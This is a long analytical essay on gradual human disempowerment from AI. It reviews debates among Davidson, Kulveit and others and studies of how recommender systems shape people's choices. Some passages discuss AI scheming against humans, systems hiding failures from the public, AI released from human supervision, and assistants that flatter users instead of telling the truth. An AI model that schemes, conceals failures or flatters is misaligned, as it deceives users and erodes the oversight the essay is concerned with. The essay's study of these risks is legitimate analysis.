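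These cases show that a government can stop a race among companies it can inspect and punish. They are much weaker evidence about races between governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The two also present social media, whose feeds run on recommendation algorithms, as a case that turned out differently from cars and aviation. One likely reason is that everybody can see a car has failed when it crashes, but no such event reveals that a feed is serving its users slightly badly.

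The essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful, because AI systems have since narrowed the gap with professional forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's scenario is also less reassuring to anyone who expects superintelligent AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, notes that their division of labour between people and machines does not apply to such AI, an idea Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent in its usual form.

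In their later writing the pair focus on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes that the first essay should have been clearer that resilience matters for both diffuse harms and catastrophes. They defended the idea again after the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects had looked normal so far but thought its dangers might justify extraordinary government action.

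Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, answered that restricting access to powerful models gains a few months at most, because openly available ones soon catch up, while better software patching or screening of synthetic DNA orders helps wherever the threat comes from. But they admitted that resilience requires legislators, agencies and many local bodies to work together, and that the American federal government is bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points. Even on transparency and auditing, where both camps agree, they had yet to see concrete federal action. They were writing about deliberate misuse. A slow loss of control would be harder for the same institutions to deal with, because no attack would force them to act.

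### Why a warning may not be enough

A warning is of limited use to someone who would lose too much by acting on it alone. Davidson expects leaders to overcome this problem because there are few of them and they deal with one another repeatedly.

Game theory gives his point some support. Imagine two states that decide every year whether to limit AI in their armies, with invented payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 5, and its rival gets 0. In a single year, racing pays better whatever the other side does. Now suppose the choice recurs indefinitely, and each state will race for ever once the other has cheated. Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this one. Holding back is then at least as good as cheating if

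3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least 0.5. Governments that care about next year at least half as much as about this one can keep the agreement.

The calculation assumes that a cheated state can retaliate. If one year's lead leaves the rival helpless, the cheat gets 5 every year, and no value of δ makes it worth holding back. A defender of the paper described a contest of this kind in the online discussion. Two teams of humans, each with its own AI, compete for a week, and only the more powerful team survives. One team tells its AI to make it as powerful as possible. The other adds that its humans must stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would win and that its humans would no longer be running it. A critic asked why both teams couldn't survive. The disagreement is largely about how quickly a state or company can recover from falling behind.

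Even when an agreement would benefit everyone, the parties have to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct. Smarter negotiators might find one faster, but they might also get better at making threats. A co-author of the paper, commenting on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, said the empirical crux was whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to positions they could not abandon. States with weaker diplomats might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trap. He said he was not certain which would happen.

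The Collective Intelligence Project is more hopeful about personal AI representatives, at least within one country. In its example, a state plans to phase out petrol cars, and each citizen's agent works out what the change would cost her family and what it would do for the air she breathes. Legislators then learn on what terms people would accept it. This could solve problems that persist because nobody knows what the others would agree to. Rivals who know each other's terms but distrust each other have a different problem, which Davidson himself describes in a section arguing the paper's side as strongly as he can. Before one country's AI could vouch for another country's AI, it would have to inspect that AI's training data and code. The second country would refuse because it has no reason to trust the inspector.

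Kulveit's other objection, in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025), is about timing. He asks how anyone would get a superhuman AI that was loyal to them personally. A powerful company or a government will probably have built it, and the process of building it will have shaped whose interests it serves. While people wait for such an adviser, weaker AI will be at work inside these institutions for years, making people less necessary to them.

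The shell games in his title refer to another pattern he has met in discussion, in which specialists in the economy, the state and culture each shift the burden of protecting people to one of the other two, although the same change is weakening all three. Kulveit also suspects that people avoid the argument, partly because of their jobs and funding. One commenter replied that he was overcomplicating things, and that most people simply hear a short summary of the argument and think it's wrong. This reply doesn't refute Kulveit's point about shifting the burden, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

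The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with Kulveit and colleagues but thinks Davidson's plan "could work" if researchers had really aligned an AI smarter than themselves and asked it how to prevent disempowerment. He would not want this as the main plan, because people may take irreversible steps first. For example, a developer who has released a model for anyone to download cannot later retrieve every copy, even with the AI's advice.

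Giving every person an AI adviser would also not give every party an equally strong one. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025), Kulveit supposes, for illustration, that individual people hold 60 percent of the agency in today's world, and corporations and states 20 percent each. When each person gets an AI representative, corporations and states will surely get them too, and they can pay for much more computing power. People have always faced better-funded opponents, but companies have so far relied on human brains, so somebody suing a large firm could hope to outsmart its lawyers. A person relying on a cheap model has little hope of outsmarting a company that uses an expensive one. A company's AI systems can also share information and act as one, while millions of personal representatives pursue millions of different aims.

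Kulveit still wants people to have these representatives because they would help somewhat. He thinks people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. The value of a personal representative therefore depends on who controls the stronger ones.

### Control by owners and officials

If agency moves from ordinary people to companies and states, the obvious suspicion is that company owners and state officials will gain it.

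Davidson's argument starts with income. Suppose an economy run by AI produces 1,000 units a year. If AI systems own nothing and earn nothing, all 1,000 go to people who own companies, land and data centres. Now suppose the law lets AI systems earn wages totalling 400. Since anyone can cheaply run more copies, competition should push wages down towards what the systems cost to run. The systems would then spend nearly all of the 400 on computing power, returning the money to whoever owned the computers. If the systems earned much more than they needed, a government could tax away over half and give it to people. Superhuman AI could meanwhile invest the owners' money for them, so their share need not shrink.

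He admits this would be unfair, because only a small fraction of people own much capital and wealth would become extremely concentrated. To remedy this, he proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the proceeds, and require them by law to invest the money and spend only the returns. This would give people an income that didn't depend on the government's annual budget.

Davidson thinks the owners would also keep their influence over culture, because even if AI made most films and articles, people with money would decide which ones were profitable.

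A defender of the paper objected that the reasoning about wages would also imply, wrongly, that companies can't build up wealth. Competition pushes companies' revenue towards their costs too, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the surplus and end up dominating a market. AI systems could do the same if they were allowed to keep what they earned. Davidson's version of the argument is strongest where the law bars AI systems from owning any property.

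Kulveit's main answer was that property and taxation both depend on a state that enforces them. As Davidson pointed out, they already do, but people today can fall back on wages. A worker who loses her savings can earn again. If nobody could live by working, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

He also doubted that owning something would continue to mean controlling it. The British tax authority collects customs duties in the King's name, as its predecessors have done since about the thirteenth century. The king once had a large say in the duties and could spend the revenue, but he now has very little say in either. Another commenter objected that English kings had noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, and James II was deposed. The monarchy shows that a formal right can outlast the power behind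 it, but it is a weaker model for gradual disempowerment because, as Davidson would expect, other people took the power, often with armies.

Kulveit's reply about institutions is harder to dismiss. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than directs it. A chief executive, for example, pursues growth because she would lose her job if she neglected it. Similarly, AI systems working for a ministry would serve the ministry's interests, and the minister would mostly sign what they produced. The alternative is government AI that obeys one leader personally. That would be close to dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to resist it. Davidson asked why ministers would not foresee their loss of control and change the systems' goals. He also pointed out that a state's formal purposes include protecting its people, so a system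 that faithfully served those purposes should protect people too.

In an exchange that Mowshowitz reports, the economist Tyler Cowen expected people to own the AI, and many competing systems to hold one another in check. He argued that societies rarely unite to exploit a lone individual, even though she would have almost no bargaining power if they did. Mowshowitz replied that the paper's argument does not require AI systems to conspire. Owners would release them from supervision one at a time, because an AI that is free to pursue a goal does so more efficiently than one that must keep asking permission. Competition between the systems would add to the pressure to release them. Cowen's checks and balances would therefore protect people only if people still took part in the checking.

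### Three conditions for humans staying on top

In the comments on the paper, one reader proposed three conditions that, if met, would make it likely that some humans stayed in control. A co-author responded to each but warned that the other authors might disagree.

The reader wanted AI honest enough that its makers could prevent gross lying and tampering with measurements if they cared to. He was not sure this would happen. He put the chance that AI able to replace humans would scheme against them at perhaps 20 percent, and added perhaps 10 percent for gross dishonesty without scheming. The co-author thought this kind of honesty was probably achievable but would not be enough, because businesses and propagandists do much of their harm without outright lies, by selecting true facts and pursuing a target ruthlessly. The reader's condition would rule out Christiano's scenario, in which systems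 hide failures from the public, but would allow a feed that accurately reports a string of rare crimes.

The reader's next condition was that nobody should give AI systems strong rights, particularly property rights, before they are fully aligned. The co-author expected this condition to weaken first. He agreed that the law might hold, but he thought competition would lead people to hand AI the decisions anyway, and that supervision would be difficult. For example, an AI can direct spending without its own bank account if a human owner approves every payment it proposes.

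The reader also assumed there would be no global war bad enough to make reckless measures look sensible. The co-author largely agreed, but noted that states might hand more decisions to AI simply because they feared a war.

They differed more sharply over what owners know. The reader expected owners to understand what their AI was doing and to change it if they disliked the results. The co-author answered that he knew very little about what the companies he owned shares in were doing, and that many chief executives did not understand most of what happened in theirs. He added that an executive who discovered something harmful might find every competitor doing it too. The reader replied that shareholders know little today and still get their dividends. He asked for a step-by-step account of how they would lose their purchasing power, which nobody in the exchange gave. He also asked what would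 stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building golden statues to AI.

Davidson comes closest to supplying them, in a scenario that challenges his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models. People who deploy AI with slightly wrong aims gain on those who hesitate, and they come to believe whatever justifies their success. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that keep more than 99 percent of the value for purposes nobody chose. Hundreds of officials and executives see parts of this, but they distrust one another too much to act. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but unlikely, because he expects power to be in fewer hands, which would make agreement easier. His two reassurances are in some tension, because as power becomes more concentrated,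 those who hold it can more easily keep AI under human control, but everyone else benefits less from that control.

The difference between the rival readings may be small for most people. Davidson accepts that economic, political and cultural losses could feed one another until all but a small elite had lost their influence, without anyone in that elite trying to seize power. He counts this as concentration of power. One commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gave an extreme example, arguing that humanity's potential would technically survive if a single billionaire ruled the Earth after killing almost everyone outside his circle, an idea another commenter found disgusting.

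The distinction still matters for what people should do. If humans are collecting the power, others can identify them, tax them, vote them out or break up their companies, at least for a time, and laws that make someone answerable for each system will help. If the people at the top are approving decisions they don't understand, removing them changes little, and the useful measures are those that help people understand the systems again or slow the systems down.

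### When delegation is self-government

Davidson questions the assumption behind all of this, that a decision handed to AI is a loss for somebody. He writes that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that nobody would let a ten-year-old make big decisions just to respect the child's autonomy. An aligned AI that was better informed and better motivated could get people more of what they want, which he says could increase "our effective control of the situation". Refusing to delegate might then be a grave mistake.

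He means control over outcomes. The stricter sense of effective control used so far also includes the ability to notice a bad decision and replace it with a different one that lasts. One kind of control can increase while the other decreases. An airline passenger has far more control than a walker over where she will be tonight, but far less over the route.

Another commenter on Mowshowitz's essay compared using corrigible AI, by which he meant AI that acts as a part of its user instead of as an independent agent, to gaining prosthetic legs. Using an independent agent would be more like being carried in a chair. Both get a person up the hill, but she chooses each turn only if she has the legs. He admitted that this kind of AI was still a concept, far from a technical plan.

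Philosophers have long asked whether somebody who lets others decide can still govern herself. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons are distinguished by having wants about their own wants, the second-order desires that Brown finds missing from recommender data. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), treated autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's wants and either accept them or try to change them. On that account, a monk who lives by the rule of his order may be governing himself if he endorses the rule when he thinks about it, and the number of decisions a person makes for herself is a poor measure of her autonomy. John Stuart Mill had set a limit on handing over decisions in *On Liberty* (1859), where he argued that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery because the sale gives up the freedom to reconsider.

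Based on these ideas, delegation arguably remains self-government if the person knows roughly what she is handing over and to whom, would endorse the arrangement on reflection, and can revoke it in practice. A right to end his contract would do little for Mill's slave if using it cost more than he could ever earn.

An index fund does well on all three counts. It buys the shares on a published list, usually in proportion to each company's market value, and states its fee. The investor knows almost nothing about the companies, but she understands the rule and can give a good reason for following it, which is that most people who pick their own shares do worse. She can usually sell within days, though she may owe tax. But she may not realise that the fund's managers normally vote at shareholders' meetings in her place. The arrangement also depends on people who don't use it, so delegating in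 this way can be wise for one person but stop being wise if everyone does it. If nobody studied companies any more, share prices would carry no information, and following the market would be a bad rule.

A video feed is easier to leave than a fund but harder to understand. A viewer who knows that it orders clips by predicted response still can't tell why a particular clip came next, or what the operator changed last week. Viewers also differ in whether they endorse their use of the feed. One woman watches for forty minutes and is content when she thinks about it later. Her brother deletes the app every year and reinstalls it a month later. The same software, with the same settings, leaves her autonomy intact but not his, and the difference can't be detected by counting the hours they spend on it.

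Whether a shopper's delegation to a buying agent stays voluntary depends partly on its terms and the designer's choices. She can give the agent a price limit and a list of brands to avoid, and she gets a receipt, so she knows more about its decisions than about those of a feed. But if it secretly earns a commission on one brand, she has not agreed to the actual arrangement. She can revoke its access to her card at any time, but this right becomes less useful as she forgets what shoes cost. The agent could help keep that right useful by showing her two rejected pairs with every purchase, which would take a minute of her attention. Making actions reversible, as Narayanan and Kapoor advise, would also help keep the delegation voluntary.

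### Where the wish to delegate comes from

People's endorsement on reflection is a good test only if they reach it through their own thinking. A service that influences what its users want may also lead them to approve of that influence, which would make it seem justified.

Kulveit's central complaint about economic answers to the problem is that economists usually take people's preferences as given and ask whether markets satisfy them. He thinks culture largely creates those preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture influences what its buyers will demand. His example is political talk on X, where some anonymous accounts that influence right-wing American users belong to people in India and Pakistan with very little money. Kulveit says these people affect what Elon Musk thinks, although Musk is more than ten million times as rich. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit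 predicts that people will find the risks of AI painful to think about and so will be drawn to ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. A society that adopted one of these ideologies might sincerely endorse its own disempowerment.

Davidson answered that people will own the systems that produce culture. He also expects a kind of natural correction, in which people who fall for harmful content visibly do badly and lose status, and others copy those who flourish. But if nearly everybody uses the same feed, there will be no group of flourishing abstainers to copy.

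A commenter gave a better reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, although he was hostile to it, because no royalist was as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If a small part of the world's AI output were enough to make arguments for human control as engaging as any against it, people could choose between them on their merits. That assumes the service ranking the arguments treats both sides alike.

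Davidson's own best argument for the paper's side, assuming researchers have solved alignment, also concerns what people want to hear. Companies might be able to build truthful AI but choose not to sell it, because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political side. Governments might prefer flattering advisers too. People would then never get the warning that so much of the optimism depends on, even though no AI had disobeyed anyone. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. He still doubts it, because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that habit may carry over to matters they can't check. User ratings wouldn't settle the question, because people often give high ratings to conversations in which an assistant takes over too much.

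The philosopher John Christman suggested in the 1990s that autonomy depends on how a desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Someone probably won't mind learning that she came to love folk music because of one automated recommendation, but she may well mind learning that she can no longer sit through a film because she was rewarded for skipping through a feed for three years. Christman's test doesn't treat every influence as manipulation, which would make teachers and friends threats to autonomy.

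### Where the views part

Much of the argument concerns AI that does not exist yet. But several of the disagreements are about facts, and evidence from existing services and institutions can bear on them:

1. How much do people really rely on what a service puts first, and would they choose differently without it? If the influence is small, there is less to take back.
2. Do users notice when a system starts to serve them badly? Davidson's plan to respond later needs them to, and Narayanan and Kapoor's needs auditors and managers who do.
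3. Do people who delegate keep enough skill to judge the results and take over, or can they regain it in reasonable time?
4. When people dislike a service, can they leave, and does it help if many of them leave together?
5. Can a firm or state that moves more slowly than its rivals recover later? If a short delay is fatal, warnings and repeated negotiations lose most of their value.
6. Does better information make agreements easier, or does it mostly make the parties better at bargaining against one another?
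7. Do the owners and officials in charge of automated systems actually redirect them, or do they approve what they no longer understand? This separates a concentration of power from a loss that includes the powerful.
8. As states and companies need less human labour, do citizens keep their income and influence? The capital-income argument depends on courts and tax offices that continue to act for them.
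9. Do services change what people want in directions they would have rejected beforehand, and do the old wishes return when the service is gone?

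## How much people depend on recommendation systems

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommendations drive about 80 percent of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. But *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people would use Netflix only 16 percent less if it recommended titles at random. Both figures can be right, because people who find most of their programmes through recommendations may still find something else to watch when the recommendations are poor.

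### Where the 80 percent comes from

The number of hours comes from Netflix's *What We Watched the First Half of 2026* (2026), which gives no share for recommendations. The 80 percent comes from *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015) by Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, two Netflix employees. Members streamed about 100 million hours a day then and stream more than 500 million now, so Aridor and colleagues have in effect applied an eleven-year-old share to five times as much viewing. Netflix has since rebuilt much of its recommender, and today's share could be a good deal higher or lower. Jayakar, in *From Dopamine Hits to Deliberate Decisions*, cites a company statement that put the share above 80 percent, but it dates from 2017 and is nearly ten years old too.

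The original claim was also modest. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that the recommender "influences choice" for about 80 percent of hours watched on Netflix, and that the other 20 percent came from search. They counted almost everything on the screen as part of the recommender, including the Continue Watching row, which lists programmes the viewer has already started. If someone opens Netflix to watch the next episode of a series and finds it in that row, her viewing may therefore count towards the 80 percent, even though she had already decided what to watch.

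### What would happen with worse recommendations

Zielnicki and colleagues tried to work out what viewers would do if Netflix recommended different things. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American subscribers, who could choose from roughly 7,000 titles. In their model, a title's appeal to a viewer on a given day has three parts:

appeal = match with her tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + chance

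The viewer picks the title that appeals to her most, or does something else if nothing on Netflix appeals enough. The model estimates her tastes from what she has watched. The bonus for a recommended title reflects that the recommendation makes her notice it and that she takes its place on her screen as a sign she will like it.

This bonus is hard to measure because Netflix mostly recommends titles to people who would like them anyway. If Netflix recommends a new baking show to fans of baking shows and they watch it, the recommendation may have had very little effect. Zielnicki and colleagues addressed this problem by using the small random variations that Netflix adds to homepages to learn about its users. They then replaced the real recommendations in the model with three cruder kinds.

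| Recommendations | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization, a standard method in 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here means the chance that a subscriber watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it is 0.5 if two titles split all viewing equally and 0.1 if ten do. Showing everyone the same hits recovers an estimated 4 of the 16 points lost with random titles. Matrix factorization, the old personalised method, which predicts a person's tastes from patterns in what many people watch, recovers an estimated 12.

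Netflix tested the model in an experiment on eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, it showed each group more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and less of everything else. The model predicted well what people would watch instead, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual viewing. But the experiment changed the homepage about as much as Netflix's routine tests do. Filling the homepage with random titles would be a far bigger change, so the 16 percent figure is an extrapolation. Zielnicki and colleagues think it is probably too low, because their model assumes that viewers keep trusting the recommendations after they become useless.

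### A hundred evenings

An example shows how the two figures can both be true. Suppose subscribers watch something on 100 evenings, picking a programme from the recommended rows on 80 and searching for one by name on 20. Netflix then fills the rows with random titles. The 20 searches go ahead as before. On the other 80 evenings, subscribers search for a programme they already had in mind on 30, settle for a different programme on 34, and give up and read a book on 16. Viewing falls by 16 percent, from 100 evenings to 84, although recommendations used to lead to 80 percent of it.

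The example simplifies a little, because the 80 percent counts hours and the 16 percent counts days. The split between the 30 evenings and the 34 is invented, and neither Netflix figure shows the real one. This split matters a great deal for control. In the example, the recommender determined what people did on 50 evenings, because without it they would have watched something else on 34 and nothing on 16. If they would have searched for the same programme on 60 evenings and settled for another on only 4, the recommender would have determined what they did on just 20 evenings.

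The 80 percent figure measures how often Netflix has an opportunity to influence a choice. The 16 percent figure is better evidence of whether people could manage without good recommendations, and it suggests that most people could on most days. But they would still have a search box, a list of half-finished series and a catalogue that someone else had selected.

### Programmes depend on recommendations more than viewers do

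For individual titles, Zielnicki and colleagues also compared how likely a viewer is to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average viewer is to watch it without a recommendation. They split the difference into three parts. Selection, Netflix's choice of people who already like that kind of title, accounts for 51.3 percent. Exposure, the effect a recommendation would have on an average viewer, accounts for 6.8 percent. Targeting, the extra effect on the people Netflix picks, accounts for the remaining 41.9 percent.

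Recommending a title affects the people who receive the recommendation through both exposure and targeting, which together make up 48.7 percent of the gap. Exposure alone makes up 6.8 percent. Suppose an average viewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a certain film on a given day. According to the study, recommending a title to average viewers roughly triples their chance of watching it, so exposure adds 2 in 1,000. If that is 6.8 percent of the gap, selection adds about 15 in 1,000 and targeting about 12. The film's likely fans would then have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. The recommendation nearly doubles the film's audience among them, so roughly half of those who watch would have done so anyway.

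A viewer who never sees a film listed will usually watch another, so she loses little without good recommendations, but the film's producer can't replace the lost audience so easily. Aridor told Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) that many titles would get few viewers if Netflix didn't recommend them to the right people, and that moderately popular titles with a strong niche gain the most. A recommender can therefore greatly influence which programmes succeed, and perhaps which ones get made, even if each viewer could easily live without it.

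### Two months of improvements

Aridor and colleagues report an experiment on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers. For 60 days between February and April 2025, Netflix froze the recommender for some of them and gave the others every improvement its engineers released. The researchers counted only the first play in each session, so that a run of episodes would not count several times. The share of these plays that came from recommendations was 0.5 percent higher, in relative terms, among people with the improved recommender. A share of 60 percent, for example, would rise to about 60.3 percent.

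Two months of routine work raised hours of viewing by 0.37 percent and days with any viewing by 0.21 percent. Aridor and colleagues point out that 0.21 percent is about a twentieth of the 4 percent that the model attributes to progress since the method Netflix used ten years earlier. Two months is only a sixtieth of ten years, so either the recommender is now improving about three times as fast as it used to, or the experiment and the model don't measure quite the same thing.

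It is less clear that viewers were better off. Those with the improved recommender watched 1.3 percent more titles for at least half an hour and gave 0.57 percent more thumbs-up ratings, but the proportion of titles that received a thumbs-up fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suspect that the extra programmes people watched tended to be ones they liked less. Even if viewers saw more programmes they liked, some might have preferred to spend the extra time with friends.

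The experiment's researchers all worked for Netflix during the project. Of the six who built the model, five were employees with a financial stake in the company and the sixth was a paid contractor. Netflix benefits from evidence that its recommender is valuable and spreads viewing over many titles, so the favourable results on variety deserve some caution. The company has no obvious reason to make its recommender look less important than it is, which makes the fairly low figure of 16 percent more credible. Outsiders can't easily check either result. Pappalardo and colleagues note that technology companies own most of the data in this field and are generally reluctant to share it.

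### When the recommendation is plainly worse

Netflix tries to recommend programmes that people will watch and like, so researchers who want to know how people respond to bad recommendations have to build a recommender that gives them. *Algorithm Overdependence* (Banker and Khetani, 2019) describes five experiments that did this.

In one experiment, 157 people chose from six portable chargers. Two of the chargers were worse versions of two others, with the same design but a higher price or less capacity, so nobody had a good reason to choose them. Without recommendations, 9 percent of people chose one of the worse chargers. When an algorithm that had supposedly analyzed their preferences recommended those chargers, 49 percent did.

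People might have overlooked the better chargers. Banker and Khetani checked this with headphones, asking some participants to choose a pair before they saw any recommendation. About four in five picked the better version. Some of these participants then saw a recommendation for the worse version, and 38 percent of them changed their choice, compared with 14 percent of those who saw a good recommendation. Some people therefore gave up a better choice they had made a few minutes earlier.

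Bad recommendations misled people even when the products were easy to compare. In one experiment, 533 people chose a charger, with some seeing two facts about each option and others seeing nine. Of those given bad recommendations, 45 percent chose a worse charger, compared with 6 percent of those who got no recommendations. Having fewer facts to compare didn't protect them.

People seemed to follow the algorithm more often when they thought it knew more than they did. Banker and Khetani asked 120 students to choose a treatment for an injured muscle. Students who were new to the options followed the algorithm 76 percent of the time if they believed it was a mature system, but only 50 percent if they believed it was an early prototype. Students who had first compared the treatments in ten practice choices trusted the mature system no more than the prototype. This hints that practice protects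 people, although the groups were small.

Warning people about false information helped less. In the last experiment, some of the 200 participants read an article about false information online before they shopped. The article cut the share who chose a worse charger from 35 to 18 percent on a website that looked suspicious, but made no clear difference on an ordinary-looking one.

The participants were students and paid online volunteers with little at stake, and many may have assumed that the algorithm knew something the product table didn't show. About half ignored the bad advice about chargers. Still, the task was much easier than real shopping, because the same page showed the better product's price and capacity. People who miss a bad recommendation there will probably miss subtler ones, such as a hotel that ranks high because it pays a larger commission.

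In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) measured subjects' preferences and then gave them choices through personalised recommenders. Subjects chose options of higher expected value when the recommender served only their interests. How well people choose therefore depends partly on whose interests the recommender serves, even when they make the final decision themselves.

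### When people distrust algorithms

Other researchers have found that people trust algorithms too little. In experiments published in 2015 by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it forecast better than they did. Fitzsimons and Lehmann found in 2004 that people sometimes rebel against bad advice from experts and choose the better product more often than they would have without the advice.

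The results are less contradictory than they look. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw both the forecasts and the outcomes, so they knew when the algorithm had been wrong. Banker and Khetani's shoppers never found out how a charger performed. Distrust protects people only when they can see an algorithm's mistakes. Most recommenders are more like the charger shop, because a viewer who is never shown a film doesn't learn that she would have loved it.

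Even experts may not notice poor recommendations. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt printed the lists of films that two versions of Netflix's algorithm had ranked highest for one of them, and he could not tell which list suited him better. Netflix therefore relies on large experiments instead of its staff's judgement. Users lack both the expertise and the experiments, which casts some doubt on Davidson's hope that people will notice a gradual loss of control and respond in time, at least when each step makes the advice only slightly worse.

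### Social media and shops

People probably depend more on recommendations when they have nothing particular to search for. A Netflix viewer can look for a series that a colleague mentioned, but hardly anyone opens a social media feed to find a particular post by a stranger. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes a month-long experiment in which social media users who received no personalised recommendations spent 35 percent less time on the platform. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 16 percent for Netflix, which comes from a model and counts days instead of hours.

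Zielnicki and colleagues list earlier studies of YouTube, Google News, Spotify and the furniture shop Wayfair, in which personalised recommendations led people to consume more than non-personalised alternatives did. It is therefore fairly well established that personalisation increases consumption across very different services, but the size of the increase varies too much to give a single figure for how much people depend on recommendations.

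Some of the best public figures on Facebook and Instagram use come from a lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused their owner, Meta, of holding an illegal monopoly. A federal court rejected the case in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Federal court dismisses FTC antitrust case against Meta*, the court found that Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time viewing content from friends. They spent most of their time watching videos, typically short ones made by strangers and recommended by an algorithm. In an extract printed in Tech Policy Press' *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*, Judge James Boasberg observed that ten years earlier users would have seen mostly their friends' updates.

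When users filled their feeds by choosing friends, they could roughly predict whose posts they would see. They can still add or remove friends, but they have lost most of their influence over what appears in their feeds. Like the 80 percent for Netflix, however, these figures measure how people find what they watch, not what they would do if the recommended videos disappeared.

### Do recommenders change what people want?

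A service could take up a larger share of someone's time just by serving her existing tastes better. If it also changes her tastes, she may no longer want to take back control.

Prominence affects what people choose. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) describes the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which songs that a website displayed prominently got far more plays, largely regardless of quality. The original study also reported that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But listeners may have played the prominent songs without any change in their tastes.

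*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment with 4,965 active American users in 2023. The researchers switched some users from a chronological feed to X's algorithmic feed. After several weeks, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching other users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one hardly changed their opinions.

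The experiment also suggests that the effect was so one-sided because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that it led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following these accounts after it was switched off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the algorithm still influenced what these people read. This may also explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms found little political effect when researchers switched the algorithm off. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, those experiments could not show whether the algorithm had already influenced people before the experiments began.

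University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* is evidence that a recommender can change opinions and that turning it off may not undo the change. It is weaker evidence of a permanent loss of control, because it reports no effect on which party people identified with, and part of what lasted was the list of accounts people followed, which a user can edit in a few minutes if she realises where it came from. We also don't know whether people would have objected to the change if someone had described it to them beforehand.

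A recommender that doesn't change people's tastes might still keep them from learning what those tastes are. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, study this possibility with a mathematical model and film ratings from the website MovieLens. They measure regret, which is how much less a viewer enjoys the film she watches than she would have enjoyed the best one available, added up over all her choices.

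Someone who chooses films for herself can see the genre and cast beforehand, but not whether a film drags in the middle. Even if she knows her own tastes perfectly, she loses something on an average choice, so her total loss, or regret, grows in proportion to the number of films. The recommender learns from people who have already seen them, so its mistakes shrink over time and the regret of someone who follows it grows more slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she loses half a point per film on her own, while her total regret with the recommender is twice the square root of the number of films. After 100 films, she has lost 50 points on her own or 20 with the recommender. After 400, the totals are 200 and 40, so her reason to follow the recommender gets stronger the more she watches.

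But a user who follows the recommendations sees a narrower range of films and learns less about what she likes. Rafieian and Zuo therefore calculate how badly each simulated user would choose if the recommender disappeared. Those who had followed it did worse than those who had explored on their own. In this model, people become dependent without being lazy or deceived, because relying on the recommender is the right decision each time. This process resembles the one Kaczynski described, though with much less at stake.

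The remedy in the model is to make the recommender unavailable for a small, random part of the time. Users then learn almost as much about their tastes as those who always choose for themselves, and lose only a little enjoyment. Rafieian and Zuo tested this on simulated users built from the ratings of people who had rated many films. Real viewers might rewatch an old favourite instead of exploring when the recommendations are unavailable.

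Their model also suggests a problem with the Netflix figures, because Zielnicki and colleagues infer each viewer's tastes from her past viewing, which earlier recommendations helped to shape. If Netflix steered someone towards Korean dramas three years ago and she now loves them, the Zielnicki model treats this as her own taste when it estimates what she would watch without a recommendation. The 51.3 percent it attributes to selection may therefore include tastes Netflix helped to create, and 35 days of data can't show how large that part is.

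### What viewing records can show about control

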